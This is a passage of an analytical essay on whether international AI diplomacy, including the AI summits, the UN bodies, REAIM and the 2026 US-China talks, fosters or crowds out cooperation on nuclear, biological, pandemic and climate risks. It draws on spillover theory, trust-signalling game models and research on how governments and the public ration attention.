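# Whether AI diplomacy builds or crowds out cooperation on other catastrophic risks

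## What AI diplomacy is and which other risks are at stake

For decades governments have negotiated over nuclear war, biological weapons, pandemics and climate change, all of which could kill very large numbers of people. Since 2023 they have also negotiated over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), often through the same leaders and sometimes in the same cities. The AI talks may help the older ones, compete with them for time and money, or have little effect on them.

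Events in 2026 can support each of these readings. On 22 May, after four weeks in New York, the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became the third in a row to end without a consensus document, as the Arms Control Association reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In late September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington on an incident channel through which their governments can warn each other of serious AI incidents. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, counted it among the modest results of a summit without major breakthroughs. On 19 November, the two presidents met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that they gave no time frame.

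The order of events doesn't show whether AI diplomacy helps or hinders cooperation on other risks. The nuclear statement came about eight weeks after the AI agreement, with two of the same three men present, which is consistent with the view that cooperation spreads. But the United States and China had been repairing relations since a trade truce in October 2025, which could explain both the channel and the statement. Some evidence also fits the view that diplomatic attention is scarce, since the NPT conference failed three months after governments had gathered for two separate AI meetings, in Spain and in India. However, that conference failed because of a dispute about Iran.

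### The forums of AI diplomacy

AI diplomacy here means talks and agreements between two or more governments about the risks and rules of AI. Some people use the phrase more narrowly. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of a morning's discussion among ambassadors and officials in New York, concentrates on two new UN bodies. The broader sense still excludes pledges that AI companies make to their own governments and trade measures such as American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Governments set these trade measures largely independently of the diplomacy. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November 2026, in the same week that Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that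 use AI.

The best-known forum is a series of summits that the United Kingdom began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a declaration on the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems. South Korea, France and India hosted later summits, and the subject widened over time. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 was a non-binding statement on inclusive, human-centred development of AI, as Fortune reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026); both the United States and China endorsed it. The Embassy of India in Belgrade (2026) also lists Iran as an endorser. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*.

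The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies through a single resolution. A scientific panel turns scattered research into a factual baseline, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives the 193 member states, along with companies and researchers, a place to discuss policy (Fudan University, 2026). The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity (CADE, *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The first Dialogue drew more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

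Military AI has its own meetings, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, shows how support from the largest powers has declined. China and the United States both endorsed the first outcome document in 2023, only the United States endorsed the second in 2024, and neither endorsed the third. Forty states had endorsed the third document when RSIS wrote, and the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45.

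The United States and China prefer to discuss AI with each other. Their officials first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) lists the Chinese foreign ministry and five other Chinese ministries and agencies as participants, along with the US National Security Council, State Department and Commerce Department. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official AI talks then lapsed, and Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the leading AI powers had gone more than two years without them. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks.

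| Forum | Meetings | Members | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Bletchley Park, November 2023; Seoul, May 2024; Paris, February 2025; New Delhi, February 2026 | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley; 88 countries and organisations behind the New Delhi text | Shared understanding of frontier AI risk at first; later also access and investment | UK government; Fortune |
| UN scientific panel | Preliminary report, July 2026 | 40 independent experts | Common evidence for governments | CADE |
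| UN Global Dialogue | Geneva, July 2026; New York, May 2027 | Open to all UN members; 163 countries sent delegations in 2026 | Policy discussion among governments and other interested groups | CADE |
| REAIM | The Hague, 2023; Seoul, 2024; A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 states attended in 2026 | Non-binding principles for military AI | RSIS |
| US–China dialogue | Geneva, May 2024; leaders' agreements in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, 2026 | The two governments | Exchange of views on risks and benefits; incident channel | Pakistan Today; CBS News |

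### The bodies that handle the other risks

The NPT, in force since 1970, is the main treaty on nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), bars every other party from having nuclear weapons, and commits all parties to pursue disarmament. Almost every state has joined. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail* mentions India, Israel and Pakistan as notable exceptions. The parties normally hold a Review Conference every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The five recognised powers also meet separately in the P5 process, where they can discuss doctrine, new technologies and crisis communication. That dialogue has stalled in recent years, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Separate treaties between Washington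 and Moscow limited the size of their arsenals, but the last of these, New START, expired in February 2026.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. A small support unit in Geneva serves its meetings. The convention's member states have argued for decades over whether and how anyone could verify compliance.

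The World Health Organization (WHO), also in Geneva, handles natural outbreaks. The International Health Regulations require its member states to report outbreaks that might cross borders. In May 2025, the member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement meant to improve prevention and the sharing of vaccines and treatments. They postponed negotiations on the hardest part, an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them.

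The parent treaty on climate change is the UN Framework Convention of 1992. Its parties meet every year at a "conference of the parties", or COP. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and reports on its progress.

These bodies and the AI forums are hard to compare by counting successes because their procedures differ. At A Coruña, fewer than half of the states present endorsed the text at first, but the hosts still had an outcome document. In New York, diplomats from 130 states worked on an eight-page draft, and the conference president withheld it because he saw no consensus. If the NPT conference had used voluntary endorsement, it would very probably have produced a document too, though some prominent states would not have endorsed it. The series of AI declarations and failed nuclear conferences is therefore weak evidence that governments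 now care more about AI.

### Four possible effects

*Carry-over*, which scholars usually call "spillover", means that cooperation on one issue causes cooperation on another. The US–China AI dialogue could produce it. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested the two sides could discuss how to respond if biological-weapons capabilities spread to non-state groups. If officials worked out a warning procedure for that case and then extended it to suspicious outbreaks of any origin, AI diplomacy would have caused cooperation on biological risk. Beijing may welcome a wider use of the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that the Chinese side saw the earlier round as a pillar of the whole relationship, much like past climate dialogues, whereas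 the Americans treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk.

*Crowding out* happens when work on one issue reduces the attention, staff or money available for another. Geneva is a natural place to look for it, since the WHO, the Biological Weapons Convention and the first UN Dialogue on AI all drew on the diplomats posted there. A small mission might, for example, send its only health attaché to the AI sessions and no one to the pandemic negotiations. That example is hypothetical, but diplomatic capacity is limited. RSIS remarks that states hesitate to create new multilateral platforms because of the resources needed to maintain them.

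Because talks are useful, a government can also suspend them on one issue to punish conduct on another, which is called the *hostage effect*. China did this in July 2024, when it halted arms-control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under Barack Obama, described a related attitude in an interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read*. She recalled that her Chinese counterparts would discuss crisis hotlines only in return for concessions on matters such as Taiwan or human rights. AI could be the grievance that disrupts other talks. Chinese officials used the 2024 Geneva meeting to object to American restrictions on their country's AI sector, and a government angry enough about chips might walk out of nuclear or health talks in protest. If a government suspended the AI dialogue over Taiwan, that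 would also be a hostage effect, but it would damage AI cooperation and might not affect cooperation on the other risks.

AI diplomacy may also have *no effect* on cooperation over other risks. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the conference's failure to deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Iran and the United States had both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI in February, but in May they could not agree on one paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme. More or fewer AI talks probably would not have changed either side's mind.

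When cooperation rises on several fronts at once, it is easy to miss that progress on one had no effect on another. The September summit produced the AI incident channel and an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. One may have encouraged the other, or a *common cause*, here the warmer relations between Trump and Xi, may have produced both. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that the relationship could accommodate.

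Several of these effects can occur at once in different places. The AI dialogue might help American and Chinese officials talk about nuclear risk while smaller foreign ministries shrink their climate teams. A single verdict on AI diplomacy would combine cases that have little in common.

### Comparing with a world without AI talks

The effect of AI talks on cooperation over another risk, such as nuclear war, is the difference C₁ − C₀, where C₁ is the cooperation that governments achieve on that risk while AI talks are under way, and C₀ is what the same governments would have achieved in the same period without them. Carry-over makes the difference positive, while crowding out, or a hostage effect that stops talks on the other risk, makes it negative. If a common cause alone explains progress on both, the difference is zero, even if C₁ is high and the AI talks are flourishing. Nobody can observe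 C₀, so the reliability of any claimed effect depends on how well C₀ can be estimated.

The Shenzhen declaration shows how much the estimate matters. Its most quoted line is that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders of all five recognised nuclear powers had already issued the same sentence in January 2022, almost two years before the first AI summit, in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* traces the wording to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev at Geneva in 1985. A reader who knew only about September and November might miss this history and credit the AI talks with bringing three rivals to say so. For that sentence, C₀ looks about as large as C₁.

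The promise of a nuclear-risk dialogue among the three countries is a harder case because it has no such exact precedent. But Washington had been pressing for something similar for its own reasons. Trump has wanted a three-way arms treaty since his first term, and the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that the United States had put detailed proposals to Russia and China earlier in 2026. The AI talks could have made Xi more willing to listen, but the public accounts of the meeting don't show whether they did.

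Claims of crowding out need the same care. The 2015 NPT conference failed before any of the AI forums existed, and the 2022 conference failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, so a third failure is roughly what one would expect even without AI diplomacy. Pandemic cooperation presents a similar problem. Trump ordered the United States out of the WHO in January 2025, citing its handling of Covid-19 and the size of American contributions. Comparing American engagement in 2023 and 2026 would show a steep fall as AI diplomacy grew, but the AI talks would not have caused it.

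The drafting history of the September agreements would be much stronger evidence of a causal link than their timing if it showed that the two sides modelled the military memorandum on the AI channel, or agreed to one in exchange for the other. Staff lists and budgets could provide similar evidence of crowding out if they recorded who had handled biological weapons or climate before being moved to AI, and whether anyone took over their old jobs.

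## The case that AI talks build wider cooperation

The idea that cooperation on one problem spreads to others long predates AI diplomacy, and scholars have explained it in several ways. A practical agreement may create a need for further agreements. A government may show its good intentions by making a concession that a less honest government would avoid. Experts may bring shared ideas home from abroad, and officials may use an existing channel for a new purpose. AI talks could spread cooperation in all of these ways, but not equally to every other risk.

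### Practical agreements that create a need for more

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the political theorist David Mitrany proposed that governments set aside arguments about sovereignty and cooperate through agencies with practical tasks, such as running transport or controlling disease. He hoped that people would come to value these agencies and that war would make less sense as the agencies multiplied.

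Ernst Haas made the theory more precise in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed six countries' coal and steel industries under a common authority. A common market in coal works badly if each country can still favour its own producers through freight charges, so the first agreement created pressure for others. Companies, trade unions and officials who benefited from it then lobbied for more. Haas called this process spillover.

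With AI, the process could begin with the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. If both governments did this and a company reported that its model had helped someone design a dangerous virus, the warning would be of limited use unless health officials in both countries knew who would test samples and who would inform the WHO. The AI agreement would then have created a practical need for an agreement on biological risk.

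Nuclear risk could enter the talks in the same way. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders. To arrange that, officials would have to decide how an AI warning fits with their existing nuclear procedures. It's much harder to see how AI talks would lead to cooperation on climate change, because an AI incident channel works equally well whether or not the two countries cut their emissions.

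Haas came to doubt that spillover was as automatic as he had first suggested. In 1965, Charles de Gaulle withdrew French representatives from the main decision-making meetings of the European Communities for several months, and Haas later conceded that he had underestimated nationalism and leaders like de Gaulle. He also concluded that cooperation is fragile when it rests only on practical interests. The US–China dialogue looks weaker still by his original standard. It has no common authority for anyone to lobby, and The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement among its problems. A need for cooperation on biological risk might therefore arise without anyone powerful pressing the two governments to meet it.

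### Reassurance through costly concessions

Rivals often fail to cooperate because each suspects the other of planning to cheat. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a remedy he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. A government announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whatever its rival does, and invites the rival to respond. If the rival reciprocates, the government takes a slightly larger step. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to deter an attack. Osgood also advised governments to spread their concessions over different areas of policy, so he evidently expected goodwill earned in one area to count in another.

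But a hostile government could also make small concessions while it waits for a better moment to cheat. The political scientist Andrew Kydd used game theory to address this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). He argues that reassurance is possible if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A concession is then informative when it is risky enough to deter an untrustworthy government but not a trustworthy one.

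*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a game in which two states choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation, 0 if both defect and −1 if the other exploits it. A hostile state gets 2 from exploiting the other and only 1 from mutual cooperation, so it always prefers to defect. Trust, *t*, is the probability that the other state is benign. A benign state expects 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from defecting, so it should cooperate if *t* is above 0.5. If it loses 1.5 instead of 1 when exploited, which seems reasonable for nuclear weapons, the threshold rises to 0.6.

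In Kydd's theory, the two states play two rounds, usually with smaller stakes in the first. A hostile state may cooperate in the first round if the stakes are so low that it would rather wait and defect in the second. A benign state may defect if the first-round stakes are too high. Between these extremes is a range of stakes at which only benign states cooperate, and Kydd argued that this range exists however little the two sides trust each other at the start.

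An AI concession could serve as the first round of trust-building. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 0.4 probability that Beijing is trustworthy, that a trustworthy government would certainly make the concession, and that an untrustworthy one would make it with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, Washington's trust after seeing the concession is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6*q*). If the concession is an easy statement that an untrustworthy government would make nine times out of ten, trust rises only to 0.43. If it is a step that requires real sacrifice, which an untrustworthy government would take only one time in ten, trust rises to 0.87. If nuclear cooperation needs trust of 0.6, the statement is not enough, but the step might be. Trust reaches 0.6 only if *q* is about 0.44 or lower.

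Most of what Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far seems easy to accept, even for a government that plans to cheat. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding Trump and Xi reached in November on human involvement in military decisions appears in no written statement from the talks ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The Straits Times reported Bessent as saying that it had "nothing to do with competition". This makes it easy to agree to, but a government planning to cheat would also lose little by agreeing.

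Repeating statements that take little effort to make would build trust only slowly. Even if each were independent evidence, it would take eight of them to raise trust from 0.4 to above 0.6. They are unlikely to be independent, because a government that makes one insincere statement can easily make seven more.

A government's prompt report of a serious accident in its own AI programme would be better evidence, because it could embarrass that government and expose a weakness to a rival. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Protection makes honest reporting safer, but too much would let a government send reports that reveal nothing, which would do little for trust.

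The theory also assumes that the states can begin with something less important than what they hope to cooperate on later. It isn't obvious that AI is less important to either government than nuclear risk reduction. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". If he means it, a serious limit on AI would be a larger risk than advance notice of missile tests, and it would make more sense to start with the missile notices. Only fairly narrow AI concessions, such as incident reports, are small enough to come first.

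Yoder and Haynes tested the theory in a laboratory with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates. They paired the players at random, made each one benign or hostile by assigning different payoffs, and told them the probability that their partner was benign. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much. When the first-round stakes were lowest, benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves. When they were highest, benign players made nearly 85%, and players became more confident that a partner was benign after seeing that partner cooperate. So cooperation was more informative when the first-round stakes were higher, as the theory predicted.

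But players cooperated much less than the theory implies. When they started with a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. A starting trust of 0.4 is only slightly higher. Students playing for about a dollar a round are a poor substitute for governments, so the experiment cannot show how often real diplomacy would fail. But it suggests that 0.87 is an optimistic estimate of the trust a costly concession would earn.

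### From trust on AI to trust on nuclear weapons

In the experiment, each player was either benign or hostile for both rounds, but a government might be reliable on AI and unreliable on nuclear weapons. Let *r* be the probability that conduct on AI reveals a general disposition. If it does, a concession on AI that requires sacrifice raises trust on nuclear weapons from 0.4 to 0.87; otherwise, trust stays at 0.4. Nuclear trust after the concession is therefore 0.87*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*), which exceeds 0.6 only if *r* is above about 0.43.

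| AI concession | *q* | Trust on AI | Nuclear trust if *r* = 0.25 | Nuclear trust if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap statement | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Moderately costly step | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Costly step | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Even a concession that no untrustworthy government would ever make needs an *r* above one third. Also, if success on AI helps nuclear talks, failure on AI should damage them. In this example a trustworthy government always makes the concession, so a refusal would reduce trust on AI to zero. If *r* were 0.43, nuclear trust would then fall from 0.4 to about 0.23.

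Downs and Jones, who studied reputation in international law, give a reason to think that *r* is low. They argue that all but the newest states have several reputations. A government can keep its trade agreements for decades and still cheat on arms control, because the temptations differ. Its partners know this and have years of evidence about its nuclear conduct, which a new AI agreement would not erase.

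The best reply is that some pairs of issues are more alike than others. In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus theorize that a leader's choices at home do more to shape expectations about how that leader will behave in an international crisis when the potential losses are similar and the domestic issue is prominent. If something like this also holds between two foreign policy issues, *r* could be fairly high for military AI and nuclear weapons, because in both cases a government has to give a rival information about its forces that the rival might exploit.

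The same reasoning gives some hope for pandemics. A government that reports an AI accident risks embarrassment and economic loss, much as when it reports an outbreak. Officials who saw China or the United States report AI accidents promptly might reasonably expect that country to report outbreaks better too. Conduct on AI is probably a poor guide to conduct on climate, because the costs of cutting emissions fall on industry and consumers over decades.

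*The Puzzle of Trust in IR*, a London School of Economics thesis, makes a broader claim about the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), where European and North American states, including Russia, discuss security. The thesis argues that the OSCE's confidence-building work fosters a general "propensity to trust", so that members increasingly try to give each other the benefit of the doubt. If AI talks had this effect, it would matter less how closely other risks resemble AI. But the OSCE explicitly connects security with norms such as democracy and human rights, which the US–China dialogue doesn't do. The habit also didn't survive a major war. War on the Rocks recounts that in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, the OSCE's main agreement on military transparency.

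Even trust that extends to nuclear weapons may not change what governments do. Myrick and Wang (2026), in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?*, study a related question, whether firmness in one crisis deters challengers in another. They distinguish between observers revising their view of a state, applying that view to a different situation, and then acting differently. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, thinks China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while its arsenal is smaller. More trust would not remove that motive, so Xi might come to trust Washington more on nuclear matters and still decline to negotiate limits.

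The two governments may also draw different conclusions from the same concession. If Geopolitechs is right that Beijing saw the earlier AI talks as a pillar of the whole relationship and Washington saw them as a specialised channel, Chinese officials may treat good conduct on AI as a sign of general intentions, while American officials treat it as evidence only about AI. The talks might then build too little trust on the American side for nuclear cooperation, which needs trust from both governments.

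### Experts who carry ideas between capitals

Governments sometimes cooperate because their advisers have come to understand a problem in the same way. In a 1992 article, Emanuel Adler traced this process in nuclear arms control. Around 1960, a group of American strategists and scientists argued that two enemies could make nuclear war less likely without disarming. They also warned that missile defences could be dangerous, because each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's. Some members of the group entered government, and others explained their ideas to Soviet scientists, for example at the Pugwash conferences. Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with missile defences, but in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting them.

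AI already has a similar network. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, counted 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. R. David Edelman has taken part in such talks for seven years, and in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) he and Ryan Hass discuss shared concerns about AI's use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed several "red lines" for AI systems, including one against substantially helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction.

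This last proposal shows how expertise on AI could help with other risks. To find out whether a model crosses the line, AI researchers need biologists to judge which instructions are dangerous. Chinese and American biologists who worked together on such tests might later help their governments discuss suspicious research under the Biological Weapons Convention. The two governments don't have to trust each other for this to begin, but both must allow their scientists to take part.

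Adler's case only partly supports this hope, because his experts worked on nuclear weapons throughout. The scientists in the AI dialogues also tend to argue from nuclear cooperation to AI cooperation. In their Beijing statement, they said that scientific and governmental coordination helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, and gave this as a reason to coordinate on AI. They did not predict that AI cooperation would improve nuclear diplomacy.

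Their influence on governments is uncertain too. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that former negotiators and people in AI safety have very different expectations of a deal with China. Some people in AI safety envision agreements to declare computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel suspects that Beijing may see such proposals as a covert attempt to contain its rise. If so, close association with AI safety could make a Chinese scientist less persuasive at home, including on other risks.

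### Channels that officials use again

A communication channel can outlast the problem for which governments created it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. According to War on the Rocks, the hotline eventually led to a 1987 agreement to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both countries. In 2013, the two governments gave the centres a role in cyber crises. On 31 October 2016, Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian cyber interference in the American election.

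This is good evidence that officials find it easier to adapt a channel than to build one. By 2013, the nuclear centres already had staff, equipment and agreed procedures, so the governments could add cyber incidents without arranging these again. An AI incident channel could likewise carry an urgent message about a laboratory accident or a false missile warning. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue more generally in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to acquire "a habit of talking".

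During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis telephone line. According to Kimmel, the Chinese military did not connect the call. An AI channel might work better if it gave officials routine business, since they would then know each other and have tested the equipment. But more practice would not have helped in 2023, because Chinese leaders were able to answer and unwilling to do so.

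### Who expects AI talks to help

Several officials and analysts now defend the AI talks, though they usually claim less than the theories would allow. In a speech on 10 November 2026, Bessent argued that the United States and China would continue to compete but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected them to share methods for testing advanced models. He also said that the need to manage new kinds of risk would grow as AI advanced (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*), which comes close to Haas's idea that one agreement creates a need for another. Bessent's examples are mostly dangers that AI itself makes worse, including the spread of biological weapons to non-state groups.

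Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, described the talks as part of building a constructive relationship based on mutual respect and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak. His description is broad enough to include benefits on any issue, but he did not name pandemics, climate or nuclear weapons. His emphasis on reciprocity also suggests that Beijing would expect something in return for its cooperation.

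Independent analysts are similarly cautious. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for future cooperation. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told The Straits Times that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built", and that later meetings could then take up more sensitive subjects. He named the use of AI in weapons and the copying of American models by Chinese companies, both of which still concern AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials support the talks because they think Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That could make the talks worth having even if they never helped with another risk. It could also make them less reassuring to Beijing, which might reasonably suspect that the Americans had come to collect intelligence.

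*'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) describes the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen. Trust earned through AI talks is unlikely to explain this promise, although supporters of a stronger claim could cite it. The earlier AI agreements were mostly statements that committed the parties to little, and Putin had no part in the US–China dialogue. Reuse of the AI channel would be easier to detect than trust. The case for carry-over will be considerably stronger if the nuclear dialogue starts with AI in early-warning systems, or if the officials who run the incident channel also prepare the nuclear meetings.

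## The case that AI talks crowd out other risks

On the crowding-out view, governments have limited attention, and AI takes some that would have gone to other risks. If the officials who run an AI incident channel also prepare the nuclear talks, they may have less time for the talks. Their experience with the channel may also help them prepare better, but on this view the lost time matters more.

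### How governments ration attention

In 1971, the economist Herbert Simon observed that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload*, 2015). Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so an organisation with plenty of information has to decide what to ignore. Problems use up attention too. Congressman Emilio Daddario, who moderated the session where Simon presented his essay, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), suggested that the title should also mention a "Problem-Overwhelmed World".

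The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied this idea to governments in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and later work. A government can handle hundreds of issues at once by delegating them to agencies and committees, but its leaders can handle only a few at a time. While leaders ignore an issue, specialists make small adjustments, but policy can shift abruptly once leaders take it up. Jones and Baumgartner found this pattern in American budgets, where most yearly changes are small and a few are enormous.

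Their theory implies that crowding out would be worst for decisions that only a leader can take. Nuclear specialists can continue to meet their foreign counterparts while their president negotiates over AI, but they can't agree to a new arms treaty without him. Crowding out should also be severe in small foreign ministries, where one official may handle several risks and have nobody to delegate to.

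### A 90-minute meeting

Suppose two leaders have 90 minutes to discuss six items, 15 minutes for each. Their aides then add AI, which takes 30 minutes and leaves 60 for the original six. If the aides shorten those six equally, each gets 10 minutes. If a decision needs 12 minutes of discussion, the leaders can't decide any of the six. But if the aides drop the two lowest-ranked items, the other four keep their 15 minutes and the leaders can still decide them.

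| Minutes a decision needs | Decisions without AI | With AI, equal cuts | With AI, two items dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harm depends on how long a decision takes and how the aides ration time. If 8 minutes are enough, equal cuts do no harm. If a decision needs 18 minutes, the six items would have failed even without AI. Aides who knew that a decision needed 12 minutes could do better than either rule by dropping one item and giving the other five 12 minutes each.

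If leaders drop agenda items to make room for AI, they will keep the ones they rank highest. At a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, trade and Taiwan would probably stay on the agenda, but biological weapons might be dropped because neither president faces much pressure to raise them. Adding AI could therefore end discussion of a risk that could kill millions.

Real meetings are more flexible. Leaders can run over time, and they mostly approve texts that officials have negotiated over weeks or months, so the scarce time may be a deputy minister's in the month before the summit. The example also counts only decisions on the other six items, so it doesn't show whether the AI discussion was worth 30 minutes.

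### Evidence from presidents and disaster relief

American presidents seem to ration their attention. In *The Dynamics of Foreign Policy Agenda Setting*, Wood and Peake (1998) measured presidential and media attention to the Soviet Union, the Arab-Israeli conflict and the war in Bosnia. They found that attention to one issue responded to its own past level and to events in the others. *Modeling the President's Security Agenda* (1999), using presidents' public speeches from 1986 to 1996, also found that their attention to foreign conflicts was limited. But neither study shows that cooperation suffered, because officials can keep working on an issue after the president stops talking about it.

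*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) goes further by measuring what the government did. It examined about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that American relief depended partly on whether a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics have no bearing on how much help an earthquake's victims need, so Eisensee and Strömberg concluded that the competing news had crowded out coverage of the disaster and, as a result, relief.

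The blog post *Natural disasters and news media bias* (2017) quotes a fall of three percentage points in a disaster's chance of receiving relief when the day's main news stories ran 2.4 minutes longer. Only about 20% of disasters received relief, so this is a relative fall of roughly 15%. The effects were especially large for disasters that would make the news only on a quiet day, so, as in the meeting example, the cases that lost out were already close to being ignored.

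This is the best evidence that attention to one issue can reduce what a government does about another, but it applies only partly to AI diplomacy. One government can decide quickly to send relief, whereas an arms treaty takes years and needs the other side's consent. Television coverage also matters less to pandemic negotiators, who work for months with few reporters watching. Researchers can't easily repeat the method for AI, because governments choose when to hold AI summits and may choose moments when other diplomacy is already stuck.

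### Worry and attention among the public

A related theory in psychology is that each person has a "finite pool of worry", so more concern about one danger leaves less for others. Weber (2006) argued for this in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*. Her main example was an experiment in which Argentine farmers rated their worries from 0 to 10 while planning a season's crops, then repeated the exercise with a forecast of bad weather. Their worry about climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. In both rounds, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate, with correlations of about −0.5.

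This is suggestive, but the forecast always came second, and some farmers may have lost interest in politics by then. Covid-19 was a much larger test. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. The fourth measure, its seriousness for them and their families, fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose Covid.

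Yet people talked about climate much less. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Facebook users in the United States shared 80% fewer links about climate that spring. Sharing recovered briefly in the autumn, during severe wildfires.

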